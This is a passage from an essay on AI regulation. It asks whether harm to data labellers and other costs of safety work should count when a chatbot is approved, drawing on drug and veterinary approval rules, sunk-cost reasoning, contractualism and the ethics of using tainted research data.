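Conferences can also reject a paper. According to *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (2026), NeurIPS accepted several papers in 2021 only on condition that the authors dealt with ethical problems, and rejected one on ethical grounds. In 2023 the organisers of another conference, ICLR, screened 190 papers that reviewers had flagged. By the time a conference reviews a paper, the labelling and computing are over, so rejection can protect only the people who work on future projects. Rejection is also a weak threat to a company that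 doesn't need to publish.

### From a drug trial to approval

Companies can't avoid ethics review so easily in drug trials. The FDA's version of the test, which FindLaw reproduces, applies to the trials the agency regulates, whoever pays for them, so a company has to satisfy a review board before it gives anyone an experimental drug.

Drug approval is a separate decision from ethics review. EUPATI's *Refusal of a Marketing Authorisation* lists the grounds for refusing a human medicine in the European Union. The main ones are an unfavourable balance of benefits and risks, too little evidence that the drug works, and ingredients that differ from those declared. Harm to trial participants isn't a separate ground, but it counts toward the risks because it helps the regulator predict what will happen to patients.

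In 2006, for example, six healthy men in London took an experimental antibody called TGN1412, and all six became critically ill. The ethics board and the regulator had approved the trial. The injuries showed that the dose was extremely dangerous, and the developer abandoned the drug. Another company later tested the same antibody under a different name, starting at about a thousandth of the dose. The earlier injuries were a reason for great caution, but they didn't permanently count against the drug.

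Suppose an early trial of a drug for a rare disease injures ten healthy volunteers at a high dose. The company switches to a low dose, which is harmless and spares one patient in 100 from an illness as serious as those injuries. If only 500 people ever take the low dose, the drug prevents five illnesses, while testing it caused ten injuries. A regulator who subtracted the volunteers' injuries from the drug's benefits would refuse approval. Under the usual test, the regulator compares the benefits and risks of the low dose for patients, and the drug passes.

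A labeller's illness would count for even less under this approach. A volunteer's bad reaction to a drug is evidence about patients, because they will take the same substance, but a labeller's depression after reading thousands of violent passages is almost no evidence about users, who will rarely see such text. A red-teamer's distress at something the chatbot wrote is more relevant, because a user might receive the same reply.

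Regulators protect trial participants mainly by setting conditions on the evidence they accept. If a company runs a trial abroad outside the FDA's permission system, the agency will normally accept it in support of approval only if the trial followed good clinical practice, which includes approval by an independent ethics committee and freely given consent. The FDA will still examine data from a trial that fails these conditions. A report of liver damage, for example, could protect patients however the company obtained it. The EU similarly counts trials conducted elsewhere in an application only if they followed ethical principles equivalent to its own.

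So a company that skips ethics review may have to repeat an expensive trial, whereas a company that follows the rules and injures someone doesn't lose its data. Regulators penalise improper conduct and not harm as such. (Whether anyone should use sound results from an unethical study is a separate moral question.)

These conditions also protect the quality of the data, since people pressured into a trial may hide symptoms or stop taking the drug. But a consent requirement applies even when the results are accurate. A similar rule for AI would let a regulator disregard test results from red-teamers who hadn't freely agreed to the work.

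### Environmental harm from medicines

European regulators treat environmental harm differently depending on whether a medicine is for people or animals. A company that applies to sell either kind has to assess the risk. UBA's *Environmental aspects of the authorisation of human medicinal products* explains the procedure for human medicines, which UBA, the German Environment Agency, carries out in Germany. The company first estimates how much of the drug will reach rivers:

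concentration = (daily dose × share of people taking it) ÷ (wastewater per person × dilution)

Under the standard assumptions of 1% of people taking the drug, 200 litres of wastewater per person and tenfold dilution, a daily dose of 2 milligrams gives a concentration of 0.01 micrograms per litre, which is the limit. Above it, the company has to refine the estimate or do more tests. A daily dose of 20 milligrams would give ten times the limit, but if only one person in 2,000 took the drug, the refined estimate would be 0.005 micrograms per litre and the risk assessment would usually stop there. Hormones and some other drugs need the full tests at any concentration.

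In those tests, the company studies the drug's effects on organisms such as algae, water fleas and fish, and estimates a concentration that should be safe. If the expected concentration in the environment is higher, there is a risk. UBA says that human medicines have so far always gained approval despite such risks. The authorities can add warnings and disposal instructions, but they can't refuse a medicine on environmental grounds. The Pharmaceutical Journal's *One in five drugs approved by EMA in 2021* reports that the companies behind a fifth of that year's approvals had initially failed to supply all the environmental data. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) told the journal that an incomplete assessment was not a ground for refusal.

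Environmental risk is part of the main approval decision for veterinary medicines. EMA guidance quotes the legal definition of the benefit-risk balance, which includes "any risk of undesirable effects on the environment". Regulators must refuse a medicine if the balance is negative. They must also refuse a medicine for farm animals if its active substance is toxic, builds up in living things and persists in the environment, unless the substance is essential to deal with a serious risk to animal health.

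Regulators have used these powers. *Regulatory review of the environmental risk assessment of veterinary medicinal products* (Fabrega and Carapeto, 2020) counts 19 referrals over environmental concerns, two of which led to products being withdrawn from the market because their benefit-risk balance was negative. In 2017, for instance, the EMA concluded that the benefit of using zinc oxide to prevent diarrhoea in piglets didn't outweigh the harm from zinc building up in soil.

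The difference between the two systems reflects a judgement about whose benefit can be sacrificed to protect the environment. Many people would accept more diarrhoea in piglets to protect the soil, but would not deny a cancer patient a drug to protect fish. That is a good reason to give patients' health great weight, but a weaker reason to ignore harm to fish entirely, especially when another drug works just as well.

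The EU has now changed the law for human medicines. The European Parliament gave final approval on 25 November 2026, according to EPTRI's *New EU Pharmaceutical Legislation adopted* (2026). The new law enters into force on 23 December, and most of it will apply from December 2028.

A&O Shearman's *Getting ready for the EU Pharma Package Part 2* describes the text that negotiators agreed in December 2025. Regulators will be able to refuse a medicine if its environmental assessment is incomplete or poorly supported, or if the company hasn't done enough to reduce the risks. They can instead approve it on condition that the company does further studies or takes precautions. Companies will have to update their assessments when new information appears. If a serious environmental risk emerges later and the company fails to deal with it, regulators can suspend or withdraw the medicine. EMA will set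 up a programme to identify potentially harmful medicines from before October 2005 that never had an assessment.

But regulators still won't weigh environmental harm against the benefit to patients, according to CMS's *EU pharma package*, a law firm's analysis of the draft directive. Suppose a painkiller harms fish, and its maker has assessed the harm properly and taken every reasonable precaution. On this reading, regulators must approve the painkiller if it is good for patients, however many fish die. The three approaches compare as follows:

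| Medicines | Can regulators refuse if the company neglects an environmental risk? | Do they weigh environmental harm against benefits? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human, under the old law | No | No |
| Human, under the new law | Yes | No, according to CMS |
| Veterinary | Yes | Yes |

Antibiotic resistance may be an exception for human medicines. LexBlog describes earlier proposals to include it in the benefit-risk balance when it results from a medicine's release into the environment. But CMS concludes from a later draft that the balance still excludes such indirect risks to public health.

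The new assessment for antibiotics and similar drugs also covers production, which the ordinary assessment leaves out. Companies will have to evaluate the risk that pollution anywhere in the manufacturing chain, inside or outside the EU, produces resistant microbes. A factory in India that releases antibiotics into a river would therefore matter to a decision in Europe. This goes further than Britain's reactor decisions did for foreign uranium miners, perhaps because resistant bacteria can spread to Europe. The requirement doesn't cover injuries to the factory's workers.

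## Whether harm already done should affect the decision to deploy

Drug regulators don't subtract volunteers' injuries from a drug's benefits, and there is a simple argument that AI developers shouldn't subtract their labellers' illnesses either. By the time a developer decides whether to release a chatbot, the labellers have already read the passages that made them ill. Shelving the chatbot won't cure them, so the harm is the same whatever the developer decides and isn't a reason for either choice.

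Suppose a chatbot would bring benefits of 35 and cause deployment harm of 10, and that making it safe causes process harm of 30. The developer could take any of three courses:

| Course | Benefit | Deployment harm | Process harm | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Never start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Do the safety work and deploy | 35 | 10 | 30 | −5 |
| Do the safety work and shelve | 0 | 0 | 30 | −30 |

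Before the work starts, the developer should leave the project alone, because 0 is better than −5. Once the labellers have done the work, that option is gone, and deploying is better than shelving by 25. Anyone who counts the 30 units of harm against deployment but not against shelving will compare −5 with 0, shelve the project, and lose 25 units of good. Economists call this mistake the sunk cost fallacy, which means letting a loss that nobody can recover drive a decision.

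The argument is strong, but it covers only harm that is over. If keeping the filter up to date requires the same amount of labelling again, the net benefit of deployment from now on is 35 − 10 − 30 = −5, and the developer should stop. Past harm is also evidence about future harm. A developer that expected a round of labelling to do 10 units of harm and found that it did 30 should expect the next round to do a lot of harm too.

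### The next model

Developers build one model after another. If a developer repeats this project five times and ignores past harm at each release, each decision to deploy will be correct, but the total will be −25, worse than if it had built nothing.

But the mistakes were in starting the five projects. A developer that counted process harm before each project would never have started any of them, and could safely ignore the harm afterwards. So this reply mainly supports counting the harm before a project starts. It supports counting it at release only if nobody with authority reviews the project earlier and the threat of refusing release is the only way to influence how the project begins.

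How well would the threat have to work? Each project that it deters avoids a net loss of 5. Each developer that goes ahead anyway and meets a refusal wastes a finished chatbot worth 25. The threat therefore does more good than harm only if it deters more than five in six of these projects. In general, the share has to exceed:

(benefit − deployment harm) ÷ process harm

For a chatbot with a benefit of only 15, the share falls to one in six. The threat makes most sense against projects that do a lot of harm for very little benefit.

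It is also hard to keep, because refusing the finished chatbot helps nobody who is already ill, and developers know that the regulator will be tempted to make an exception. A developer can instead try to commit itself in advance. Marginal Revolution's *When is it rational to honor sunk costs?* (2004) mentions the philosopher Robert Nozick's argument that people follow through on sunk costs as self-discipline, so that they start fewer stupid projects. A company that had promised to shelve any model whose labelling went badly would presumably plan its labelling with more care, but it might break the promise if the model was valuable.

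### Getting the harm over with first

A developer that expects a regulator to ignore past harm has a reason to finish the labelling before it asks for approval. *Judicial Discretion and the "Sunk Costs" Strategy of Government Agencies* (Cole 2003) describes a similar case, the building of the Tellico Dam by the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), an American public agency. In August 1973 a biologist found a small threatened fish, the snail darter, near the site, and that December a new law on endangered species gave the dam's opponents grounds to stop it. TVA had spent $35 million in the seven years before the discovery, and it spent another $67 million in the four years after. While an appeal was under way, crews worked three shifts a day.

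The district court refused to halt construction, although it thought the dam would very probably endanger the fish. An appeals court halted it, and the Supreme Court agreed in 1978, but Congress then exempted the dam from the law and TVA completed it.

TVA's spending helped its case in two ways. Judges don't like to waste public money, and that part of the advantage rests on the sunk cost fallacy. But the spending also meant that less remained to pay, so even a judge who avoided the fallacy and compared only future costs and benefits would have leaned towards finishing the dam.

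Cole concludes that courts shouldn't weigh money that an agency spent to exploit the balancing. Congress went further and changed the law so that, until agencies have consulted, they may not make irreversible commitments that rule out reasonable alternatives. This stops the costs from building up, whereas ignoring them afterwards would only remove the reward for incurring them.

In the example, a developer that sought approval before the labelling would be refused at −5, but it would be approved at +25 if it waited until the labelling was done. A developer could get this result without wanting anyone hurt, just by scheduling the labelling before the review, which is roughly what developers do already. This seems the best reason to give past harm some weight at release, but it applies only to developers that could have asked first or could have known what the work would do. A developer that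 honestly expected process harm of 20 had reason to think its project was worth +5. Blocking its chatbot because the harm turned out to be 30 would mostly punish it for bad luck.

### Philosophers who give weight to the past

Some philosophers deny that ignoring sunk costs is always rational. The best known is Thomas Kelly, who wrote *Sunk costs, rationality, and acting for the sake of the past* (2004). In a passage that Marginal Revolution quotes, Kelly imagines people who made sacrifices for a valuable project that they can no longer finish. Someone else can complete it and so "prevent the past efforts of others from having been in vain", which Kelly calls redeeming those efforts. Crooked Timber's *Sunk Costs* (2004) adds that Kelly is defending actions that people usually describe as honouring sunk costs, more than honouring sunk costs as such.

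In the case of labelling, this is a reason to deploy. If the developer shelves the chatbot, the labellers will have been harmed for nothing. Some of them may well care about that, since red-teamers and moderators seem to find the work more bearable when they know it protects people. Others did it for the money and may not care whether the filter is used. The developer could ask the labellers whether it matters to them.

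Doody, in *The Sunk Cost "Fallacy" Is Not a Fallacy*, gives a different reason that supports the same conclusion. If you have bought a $100 opera ticket but would rather stay at home on the night, you feel some pressure to go, because staying in would show that you had made a series of choices you would have been better off not making. Doody argues that people reasonably want to tell a flattering story about their choices, partly because others use it to judge whether they would make good teammates. That may be a good reason to go to the opera, but it is a poor reason for a company to release a chatbot, because the flattering story would hide a mistake that regulators and future labellers need to know about.

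So neither Kelly nor Doody helps someone who wants past harm to count against deployment. A debate about war is more useful here. Uzan (2020), in *Moral Sunk Costs in War and Self-Defence*, puts four views into one formula:

harm still allowed = original budget − (weight × harm already done)

The original budget is the most harm that the goal could justify. For the chatbot this is 35, the size of its benefit. The labelling has done 30, and deployment would do another 10:

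| View | Weight on past harm | Harm still allowed | Deploy? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Quota | 100% | 5 | No |
| Discount | 50%, for example | 20 | Yes |
| Prospect | 0% | 35 | Yes |
| Addition | −20%, for example | 41 | Yes |

On the discount view, the answer changes only if past harm counts for more than about 83% as much as future harm.

Lazar (2018) makes the case for discounting in *Moral Sunk Costs*. He imagines a runaway trolley heading for five people. Pulling a lever may stop it safely or send it round a loop, where it kills one person before heading for the five again. On the quota view, after one death you couldn't pull the lever again even if the only remaining risk was to somebody's finger. On the prospect view, you could go on killing people one at a time for ever, as long as each pull looked worthwhile. Lazar finds both absurd. He thinks that each failure weakens the five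 people's claim to rescue, because they have already had a fair chance and owe the victims more and more, which they could never make up for. But their lives are still worth saving, so the reason to help never disappears.

The same problem can arise in labelling. Suppose each round does 10 units of harm and has an even chance of producing a filter worth 25. Every round looks worthwhile, since its average benefit of 12.5 exceeds its harm. But after five failures, the labellers have suffered 50 units of harm, twice what the filter would be worth. Lazar's view would at some point count against another round. Uzan replies that endless fighting comes from misusing the other views, not from the views themselves. For instance, a developer that has failed five times in a row should doubt that each round ever had an even chance of success.

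When the filter works, Lazar's argument has much less force. He thinks the claims weaken slowly, which suggests a weight well below 83%. They don't weaken at all if the people who would benefit have changed since the harm occurred, and many of a chatbot's users will have signed up after the labelling ended. Lazar says decision-makers can more often disregard sunk costs in long-term policies when the population changes.

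The addition view, on which past sacrifices justify more harm, should worry users. But according to Uzan, even Jeff McMahan, who thinks redeeming past sacrifices has some value, would let this value justify harming only people who are liable to be harmed, such as soldiers fighting for an unjust cause. Chatbot users aren't liable in this way, so the labellers' suffering can't excuse releasing a chatbot that does its users more harm than good.

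### A few labellers and millions of users

In all these calculations, a unit of benefit to one person cancels a unit of harm to another. This aggregative view can justify seriously harming a few people to benefit many people slightly. In the earlier illustration, making a filter caused a loss of 31 DALYs, equivalent to about ten seconds of healthy life for each of 100 million users. On this view, the filter would be worth making if it spared each user rude remarks whose harm equalled slightly more than ten seconds of healthy life, even though making it left 100 labellers ill for three years.

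The philosopher T. M. Scanlon gives a famous counterexample to this sort of reasoning. Jones, who works at a television station, is trapped under equipment in the transmitter room and getting painful electric shocks. Rescuing him means interrupting a World Cup match that millions are watching. Almost everyone thinks the station should rescue him at once, however many viewers there are. In the version in Dougherty's *Aggregation, Beneficence and Chance*, Jones's life is at stake and billions would miss the end of the final.

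Scanlon's own theory, contractualism, is the source of PRAISE's test of what people could reasonably reject. Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, explains the two rules that keep the viewers from outvoting Jones. People can object to a principle only for reasons of their own, so they can't add their complaints together. And it is unreasonable to reject a principle because it burdens you if every alternative would burden somebody else much more. Jones's pain is worse than any one viewer's disappointment, so Jones wins. (One can reach the same verdict without contractualism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that many people who judge rules by their overall consequences would rescue him too.)

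A labeller with a three-year illness has a far stronger complaint than a user who sees a rude remark. But contractualism doesn't always favour labellers. Suppose the filter prevents the suicide of a user who would otherwise have lived another 31 years. That user's complaint is about 100 times as strong as the complaint of a labeller who loses 0.3 DALYs. If complaints can't be added together, the developer could justify making 10,000 labellers this ill to save one user. That seems wrong because the labellers would lose 3,000 DALYs in total, far more than the user would gain.

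Derek Parfit made a similar objection. In one of his cases, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, everyone will die at 30 without our help. We can either give one person 40 more years or give her and a million others five more years each. Strict contractualists have to give the one person 40 years, a conclusion Parfit thought clearly false.

Partial aggregation avoids both results. *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms* (Francis 2024) defines it as the view that enough somewhat smaller harms can outweigh a serious one, but no number of trivial harms can. The rude remarks then don't count, while 10,000 illnesses could perhaps outweigh a death. This view is probably closest to what most people believe, but intermediate cases are hard to judge. For example, the filter might also spare 1,240 users three months of mild depression each, and it isn't obvious whether three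 months is close enough to three years to count.

The station can still rescue Jones, but shelving the chatbot would not rescue the labellers, who have already been harmed. His case therefore bears most directly on whether to commission the labelling. But contractualists judge general principles, and future labellers could object to a principle that let developers release whatever they had already built, because it would affect them.

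### Judging a risk before or after it falls

When a developer hires 1,000 labellers, it knows roughly how many will fall ill but not which ones. Contractualists disagree about whether an objection should be based on the risk each labeller faces beforehand (*ex ante*) or on the illness that somebody will predictably have afterwards (*ex post*).

Their usual example is air travel, which Elizabeth Ashford introduced. Debris from planes will occasionally injure people on the ground, including some who never fly. If we judge by what happens, a severe injury is worse for the victim than missing a flight is for any passenger, so it seems nobody may fly. Ashford points out that avoiding every activity with a remote risk to people who don't benefit from it would be extremely burdensome. Johann Frick and others therefore judge the risk beforehand. A one-in-a-million chance of injury is a small burden,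 and people accept similar ones every day.

This usually makes Frick's approach the more permissive one. With labelling, it can be the stricter. The figures below come from the earlier illustration, in which a labeller has a 10% chance of losing 0.3 DALYs, and they assume that the filter prevents one suicide among 100 million users:

| When one judges | What a labeller loses | What a user gains |
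| --- | --- | --- |
| Beforehand | 11 days | 10 seconds |
| Afterwards | 110 days, if she falls ill | 31 years, if the filter saves him |

Air travel spreads a small risk over millions of people, whereas labelling concentrates the risk on a thousand people and spreads the protection over millions. Judged beforehand, each user therefore has almost nothing at stake. The answer also depends on how we describe the user. If he belongs to a group of 1,000 people in crisis, one of whom would die without the filter, his expected gain is about 11 days, the same as the labeller's expected loss. To apply Frick's approach, we need a principled way to choose between these descriptions, and it is hard to see one.

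Fried (2015) argues in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?* that many contractualist principles are really forms of aggregation, and that the rest would forbid nearly everything if applied to ordinary risks. This is a serious objection to contractualism as a complete theory, but a weaker one to the narrower idea that a developer should consider what happens to the worst-off labeller as well as the total.

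Some contractualists combine the two ways of judging, partly because of a pair of cases by Frances Kamm. Many people would let ambulances speed if this saved five patients for each pedestrian killed. But they would also let a driver brake for a pedestrian she can see, even if the delay would kill the five patients in the back. Similarly, a developer may be entitled to offer labelling work that will make some unknown people ill, but once a particular labeller reports nightmares, it can't keep sending her passages on the grounds that she accepted the risk.

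Timing also matters for compensation. Endörfer imagines Jeb, an Amish farmer who loses an arm to falling debris. The chance of this was one in a million, and full compensation would be $500,000. Paying everyone under the flight path 50 cents in advance has the same expected value, but telling Jeb afterwards that he has had his 50 cents would be callous. Endörfer argues that people who judge risks only beforehand can't explain why. They could appeal to a duty to help anyone in trouble, but if that duty stops at emergency care, Jeb is still much worse off than he needs to be. If it requires making up his loss, it also makes flying acceptable to people who judge afterwards, and judging beforehand loses its main advantage. Sama's bonus has the same weakness as Jeb's 50 cents, so a labeller who falls ill still has a claim to treatment, whether or not the developer releases the chatbot.

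### Consent and pay

The argument so far would apply equally if the labellers had been bystanders. In fact they took a job, and many people think that this makes a decisive moral difference.

Labellers' consent changes something only if they knew what the job was. A labeller needs to know what kind of material she will read, how much of it and how fast, what support she will get, and whether she can refuse a passage or quit without losing pay she has earned. She also needs to know that some people fall ill from the work, and an honest employer would have to admit that nobody can give her a reliable rate. Since people are bad at predicting how such work will affect them, she should be able to change her mind after a week of it.

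The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an example Scanlon uses to think about such choices. A city has to remove hazardous waste, so officials put up barriers and warn everyone to stay indoors, but one curious resident climbs over to look and damages her lungs. Scanlon says she has to bear the harm herself because the officials had done enough to let her avoid it. His conclusion depends on how good her opportunity to avoid the harm was, not simply on the fact that she made a choice.

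Warning a labeller about the passages is like putting up the barriers. But the resident could stay at home without losing anything, while a labeller who refuses to read the passages may lose her income. A warning protects people much less when they would lose money by heeding it, so a right to switch to other paid work would protect labellers more than a longer consent form would.

Poverty doesn't usually make her consent worthless. A patient who will die without surgery has no good alternative either, and his consent is still valid. An employer coerces someone by threatening to make her worse off than she should be, for instance by withholding wages she has earned, and offering a job is not a threat. If poor people's consent were treated as worthless, nobody could hire them for hard work either. But poverty does make it easier for an employer to get away with bad terms, and she can still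 have a valid complaint about those terms after consenting to them.

The philosopher Alan Wertheimer argued that a bargain can exploit one side even if both sides benefit and fully consent. Suppose a developer pays a labeller $200 a month for work that is worth $1,000 to it, and she could earn $150 elsewhere. She gains $50 a month and the developer gains $800. Some people see nothing wrong with this, because the developer had no duty to hire her and hiring her on poor terms is better for her than not hiring her. The usual answer is that having no duty to make a deal doesn't entitle anyone to take nearly all the gains from it, just as a man who has no duty to marry still may not treat his wife badly if he does.

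Fair terms are harder to define. Wertheimer's test was roughly whether a wage matches the price in a competitive market, which in Nairobi might well be $200. If so, the wage isn't exploitative by his test, however little it buys. Others would ask whether the wage covers a worker's needs, and wages in WageIndicator's Kenyan survey seldom did.

The bargain may not even benefit both sides. In the illustration under PRAISE, the risk of illness was equivalent to losing $250 a month. A labeller who takes on that risk and gives up $150 a month elsewhere is $200 a month worse off if she is paid $200, and $100 better off if she is paid $500. She may value the risk at less than $250. But if she accepts $200 only because nobody told her about the risk, the developer can't defend the deal by saying she gains from it.

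The exploitation of labellers is a reason to pay and protect them better, but it is a weak reason to withhold a finished chatbot, because withholding it would give them nothing.

### Using what wrongdoing produced

Some people will still feel that a developer that mistreated the people who made a filter possible shouldn't profit from it. Doctors have argued about whether to use results obtained in a far worse way. At Dachau, Nazi doctors put prisoners in freezing water to study how the body cools and how to rewarm it, and killed dozens of them. In the 1980s Robert Pozos, an American physiologist who studied hypothermia, wanted to use the results because no ethical researcher could repeat the experiments. In 1988 the US Environmental Protection Agency dropped Nazi data on phosgene gas from a study after some of its own scientists objected.

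People who would use the data say that it might save lives and that ignoring it helps none of the victims. Their opponents say that citing it treats murder as ordinary research and may lead other scientists to hope that good results will excuse them. A common compromise is to use such data only when it is important and unavailable elsewhere, and to say plainly how the doctors got it. In 1990 the physician Robert Berger examined the Dachau records and found the hypothermia work so careless, and in places dishonest, that it was scientifically worthless.

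Nothing in labelling is comparable to Dachau, so the objection that using the results insults the victims is much weaker here. But the objection about incentives is stronger, because a developer earns money from its filter and its contractor may be hiring for the next one. The Nazi doctors gained nothing when Pozos read their figures, and they weren't going to run more experiments. A second company that buys the filter without asking how it was made adds to the demand, even though it hurt nobody itself.

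Using the filter can add a further wrong if it rewards or encourages the mistreatment, or if the developer acts as though it owes the labellers nothing. It adds much less if the developer pays for their care, admits what happened and changes its practices. Unlike the people who died at Dachau, the labellers are alive, so the developer can also ask them what they want.

Discarding the filter could easily increase the total harm. If the labelling caused 30 DALYs of harm and the developer starts again with better protection that halves the rate of illness, the new labelling causes another 15. The total rises to 45, and the new filter may work no better. Drug regulators accept similar waste when they refuse data from trials without proper consent, but they announced that rule in advance, so companies can avoid the waste by following it. Discarding a filter makes sense mainly as a way to enforce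 a similar rule.

### Whose harm counts

A labeller in Nairobi has the same claim as one in London on both the aggregative and contractualist views, because neither makes a person's suffering matter less when it happens abroad. The British government set foreign uranium miners aside for reasons concerning its legal powers.

Contractualists have a harder time accounting for future people. Some of the harm from training emissions will fall on people who don't exist yet, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists future people and animals as two groups that should have a place in morality but that contractualism seems to leave out. On the aggregative view, anyone who can suffer counts, whenever they live.

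Some safety measures might also harm the model itself, if it has interests of its own. Long, Sebo and Sims (2025), in *Is there a tension between AI safety and AI welfare?*, point out that many of these measures, such as constraining models, deceiving them in tests, monitoring them and altering their goals, would be troubling if we used them on people. They see a moderately strong tension between protecting people from AI systems and protecting the systems, and they want researchers to look for measures that do both.

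Many people reject the idea that training can harm a model. A model trained on human writing will produce convincing complaints whether or not it feels anything, so its words are poor evidence. A penalty in training is a number used to change the model's weights, and it needn't be anything like pain. Nobody has a test that could settle whether a model feels anything.

One could multiply the possible harm by the chance that it is real, though every number would be a guess. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that a model can suffer and that, if it can, each hostile test causes a minute of distress with a weight of 0.5. The 198,000 attempts to get past Anthropic's new filters would then come to 0.0002 DALYs, far less than the labellers' 30. Ten billion automated tests would come to about 10 DALYs, a third of the labellers' total. If the chance were one in a million, the ten billion tests would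 come to 0.01 DALYs.

For models, unlike labellers, most of the possible harm would come after deployment. A popular chatbot may answer a billion prompts a day, many of them hostile, so if the model can suffer at all, using it could soon do more harm than testing it did. The sunk cost argument would not justify ignoring that future harm.

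## Four ways to take the harms into account

Suppose an American developer asks a European regulator to approve a chatbot that gives health advice. A contractor in Nairobi employed 1,000 labellers to read the passages that trained the chatbot's filter, and 100 of them developed an illness they would not otherwise have had. This comes to 30 DALYs, as in the earlier illustration. Over the approval period, the chatbot would prevent 400 DALYs by getting people to treatment sooner. It would cause 50 DALYs of deployment harm with the filter and 150 without it. All these figures are invented.

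The regulator could subtract the harm of the labellers' illness from the safety benefits in a single total, make decent treatment a condition of approval, or have the developer publish a separate account of the harms alongside the safety case. It could also leave the matter to labour and environmental law.

| Arrangement | Who gathers the evidence | Who decides | If there had been 10,000 labellers and 1,000 had fallen ill |
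| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single total | The developer estimates every benefit and harm | The AI regulator | Approval, in this example |
| Condition | The developer keeps records and inspectors check them with workers | The AI regulator, preferably before labelling starts | Depends on whether the developer followed the rules |
| Separate account | The developer and its contractors | The AI regulator, on safety alone | Approval, with the harm on record |
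| Labour and environmental law | Inspectors, unions and lawyers | Courts and labour or environmental authorities | Approval, though the employer may owe fines or compensation |

### Does harm to labellers make a system less safe?

One argument for keeping process harm out of a safety case is that "safe" in the top claim refers to what will happen when people use the chatbot. The labellers' illnesses don't change that, so they aren't evidence for or against the claim.

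The argument is correct about the claim, and there is also a practical reason to define "unsafe" narrowly. A hospital that hears a chatbot is unsafe needs to know whether it would hurt patients. If regulators also called a chatbot unsafe because its labellers had fallen ill, the hospital might reject a chatbot that would have helped its patients.

But a regulator has to decide whether to approve the chatbot, and showing that it is safe settles the matter only if regulators should approve every safe system. Drug regulators don't approve every safe drug, since they refuse harmless ones that don't work. In Britain, a new reactor design needs both a safety case and a minister's ruling that it is worth having. An AI regulator can therefore agree that the labellers' illnesses don't make the chatbot less safe, and still take them into account when deciding whether to approve it.

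The argument is also weaker if the filter needs regular updates. If labellers have to read another 50,000 passages after release to keep the filter working, they resemble a power station's maintenance workers, whose risks a nuclear safety case covers. A chatbot's safety case could likewise cover future labelling, even if it left out labelling already finished.

### Subtracting the harm in one total

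With the filter, the chatbot's total is 400 − 50 − 30 = 320, so the regulator approves the chatbot. With 10,000 labellers, the process harm would be 300 DALYs and the total would be 50. The regulator would still approve the chatbot because its large benefits keep the total positive, even though making the filter would cause 300 DALYs of harm and the filter would prevent only 100.

They also make the total easy to game. The developer could cancel out the harm to all 100 labellers by raising its estimate of the benefits by 8%, from 400 to 432, and nobody can measure the benefits precisely enough to prove the higher estimate wrong. The developer could also assume that the illness lasts one year instead of three. The regulator could limit this by fixing such assumptions in advance and having independent researchers assess the labellers' health.

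The arithmetic is more useful for comparing options. Suppose the developer could have used a model to label the worst passages, with people checking only a small sample. Process harm would be 10 DALYs, but slightly more abusive text would get through, so deployment harm would be 60 DALYs.

| Option | Benefit | Deployment harm | Process harm | Total before any labelling | Total once the original filter exists |
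| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deploy with the original filter | 400 | 50 | 30 | 320 | 350 |
| Deploy without a filter | 400 | 150 | 0 | 250 | 250 |
| Deploy with the substitute | 400 | 60 | 10 | 330 | 330 |
| Don't deploy | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Following the sunk-cost argument, the last column leaves out the original 30 DALYs of process harm because no choice can now undo them. Before the labelling, the substitute is the best option. Afterwards the original filter is better, because making the substitute would injure more people and the substitute would protect users slightly less. A regulator that first hears about the labelling when the model is finished can no longer get the best result.

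With these numbers, deploying without a filter is worse than deploying with either one. But if the original filter prevented only 20 DALYs of harm and no substitute existed, the developer would have done better not to make it.

### The bias from counting only the costs of safety work

A developer that wanted a cheaper or less restrictive chatbot could exploit this by saying that it was reducing filtering to protect its labellers. In the example, users would lose 100 DALYs, and the labellers would be spared 30 only if the developer decided before the work began.

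The excuse may sound better than it is because a developer can examine its labellers for harm but can only guess how much harm a filter prevents. The problem is worst for filters against catastrophes, where the guesses differ by a factor of thousands. A regulator that counted only well-measured harms would end up with weaker filters.

Making a model more capable also causes process harm. People rate answers for helpfulness and label images, some of them disturbing, and capability work uses most of the computing power, as it did for Olmo 3. If the regulator asks only about the harms of safety work, capability work will seem to cause none.

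This omission doesn't affect the choice between deploying with and without a filter, because the harm from capability work is the same either way. It matters when the developer chooses what to work on next. Suppose it can afford only one of two projects:

| Project | Net benefit to users | Process harm | Total if only safety work's process harm counts | Total if all process harm counts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
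| Teach the model to read medical images | 20 | 25 | 20 | −5 |
| Improve the filter | 12 | 10 | 2 | 2 |

Counting only the harm from safety work favours the medical images, a project that does more harm than good.

It is also debatable whether the filter's process harm should be attributed to safety. Sama's labellers had to read about abuse because OpenAI had trained its model on internet text that described it. The labelling was arguably part of producing a chatbot from such text to sell, much as fitting brakes is part of making a car. Allocation rules can divide the harm between usefulness and safety, but the regulator should first look at the total harm for the whole model.

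A regulator could also put the burden of proof on any developer that wants to weaken a safety measure for its labellers' sake. The developer would have to show that it had already tried lowering quotas, improving care and automating the labelling of the worst passages, and that users would lose less than the labellers would gain.

### Making decent treatment a condition of approval

Under this arrangement, the regulator sets rules for the labelling. It might cap the number of disturbing passages each labeller reads per day, let labellers refuse a passage without losing pay, and require honest job advertisements and treatment that continues after the contract ends. It doesn't have to estimate the chatbot's benefits or decide how many users' gains outweigh one labeller's illness. The rules protect people best if the regulator reviews the labelling plan before work starts, as an ethics board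 would.

A developer would pass or fail based on whether it followed the rules, regardless of how many labellers fell ill. This is fair to developers, but it could allow a lot of harm, because there is little evidence about which protections work. The regulator could therefore add a rule that labelling must pause if more than 5% of labellers develop an illness because of it. If the developer hired 10,000 labellers in ten successive groups, and 10% of the first group fell ill, pausing then would limit the harm to about 30 DALYs instead of 300. This would work only if the illness appeared before the next group started.

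If the developer has broken the rules and the filter is finished, refusing approval won't help the labellers. The regulator can instead withhold approval until the developer has paid for their treatment and lost earnings, but it must really be prepared to block the chatbot if the developer won't pay. In *Human layer of AI*, Runyon (2026) reports human rights adviser Cecely Richard-Carvajal's view that a company's safety process needs the power to stop launches. She is concerned with harm from using AI, but her point also applies to labellers, because a company in a hurry to launch has even less commercial reason to wait for them than for its users.

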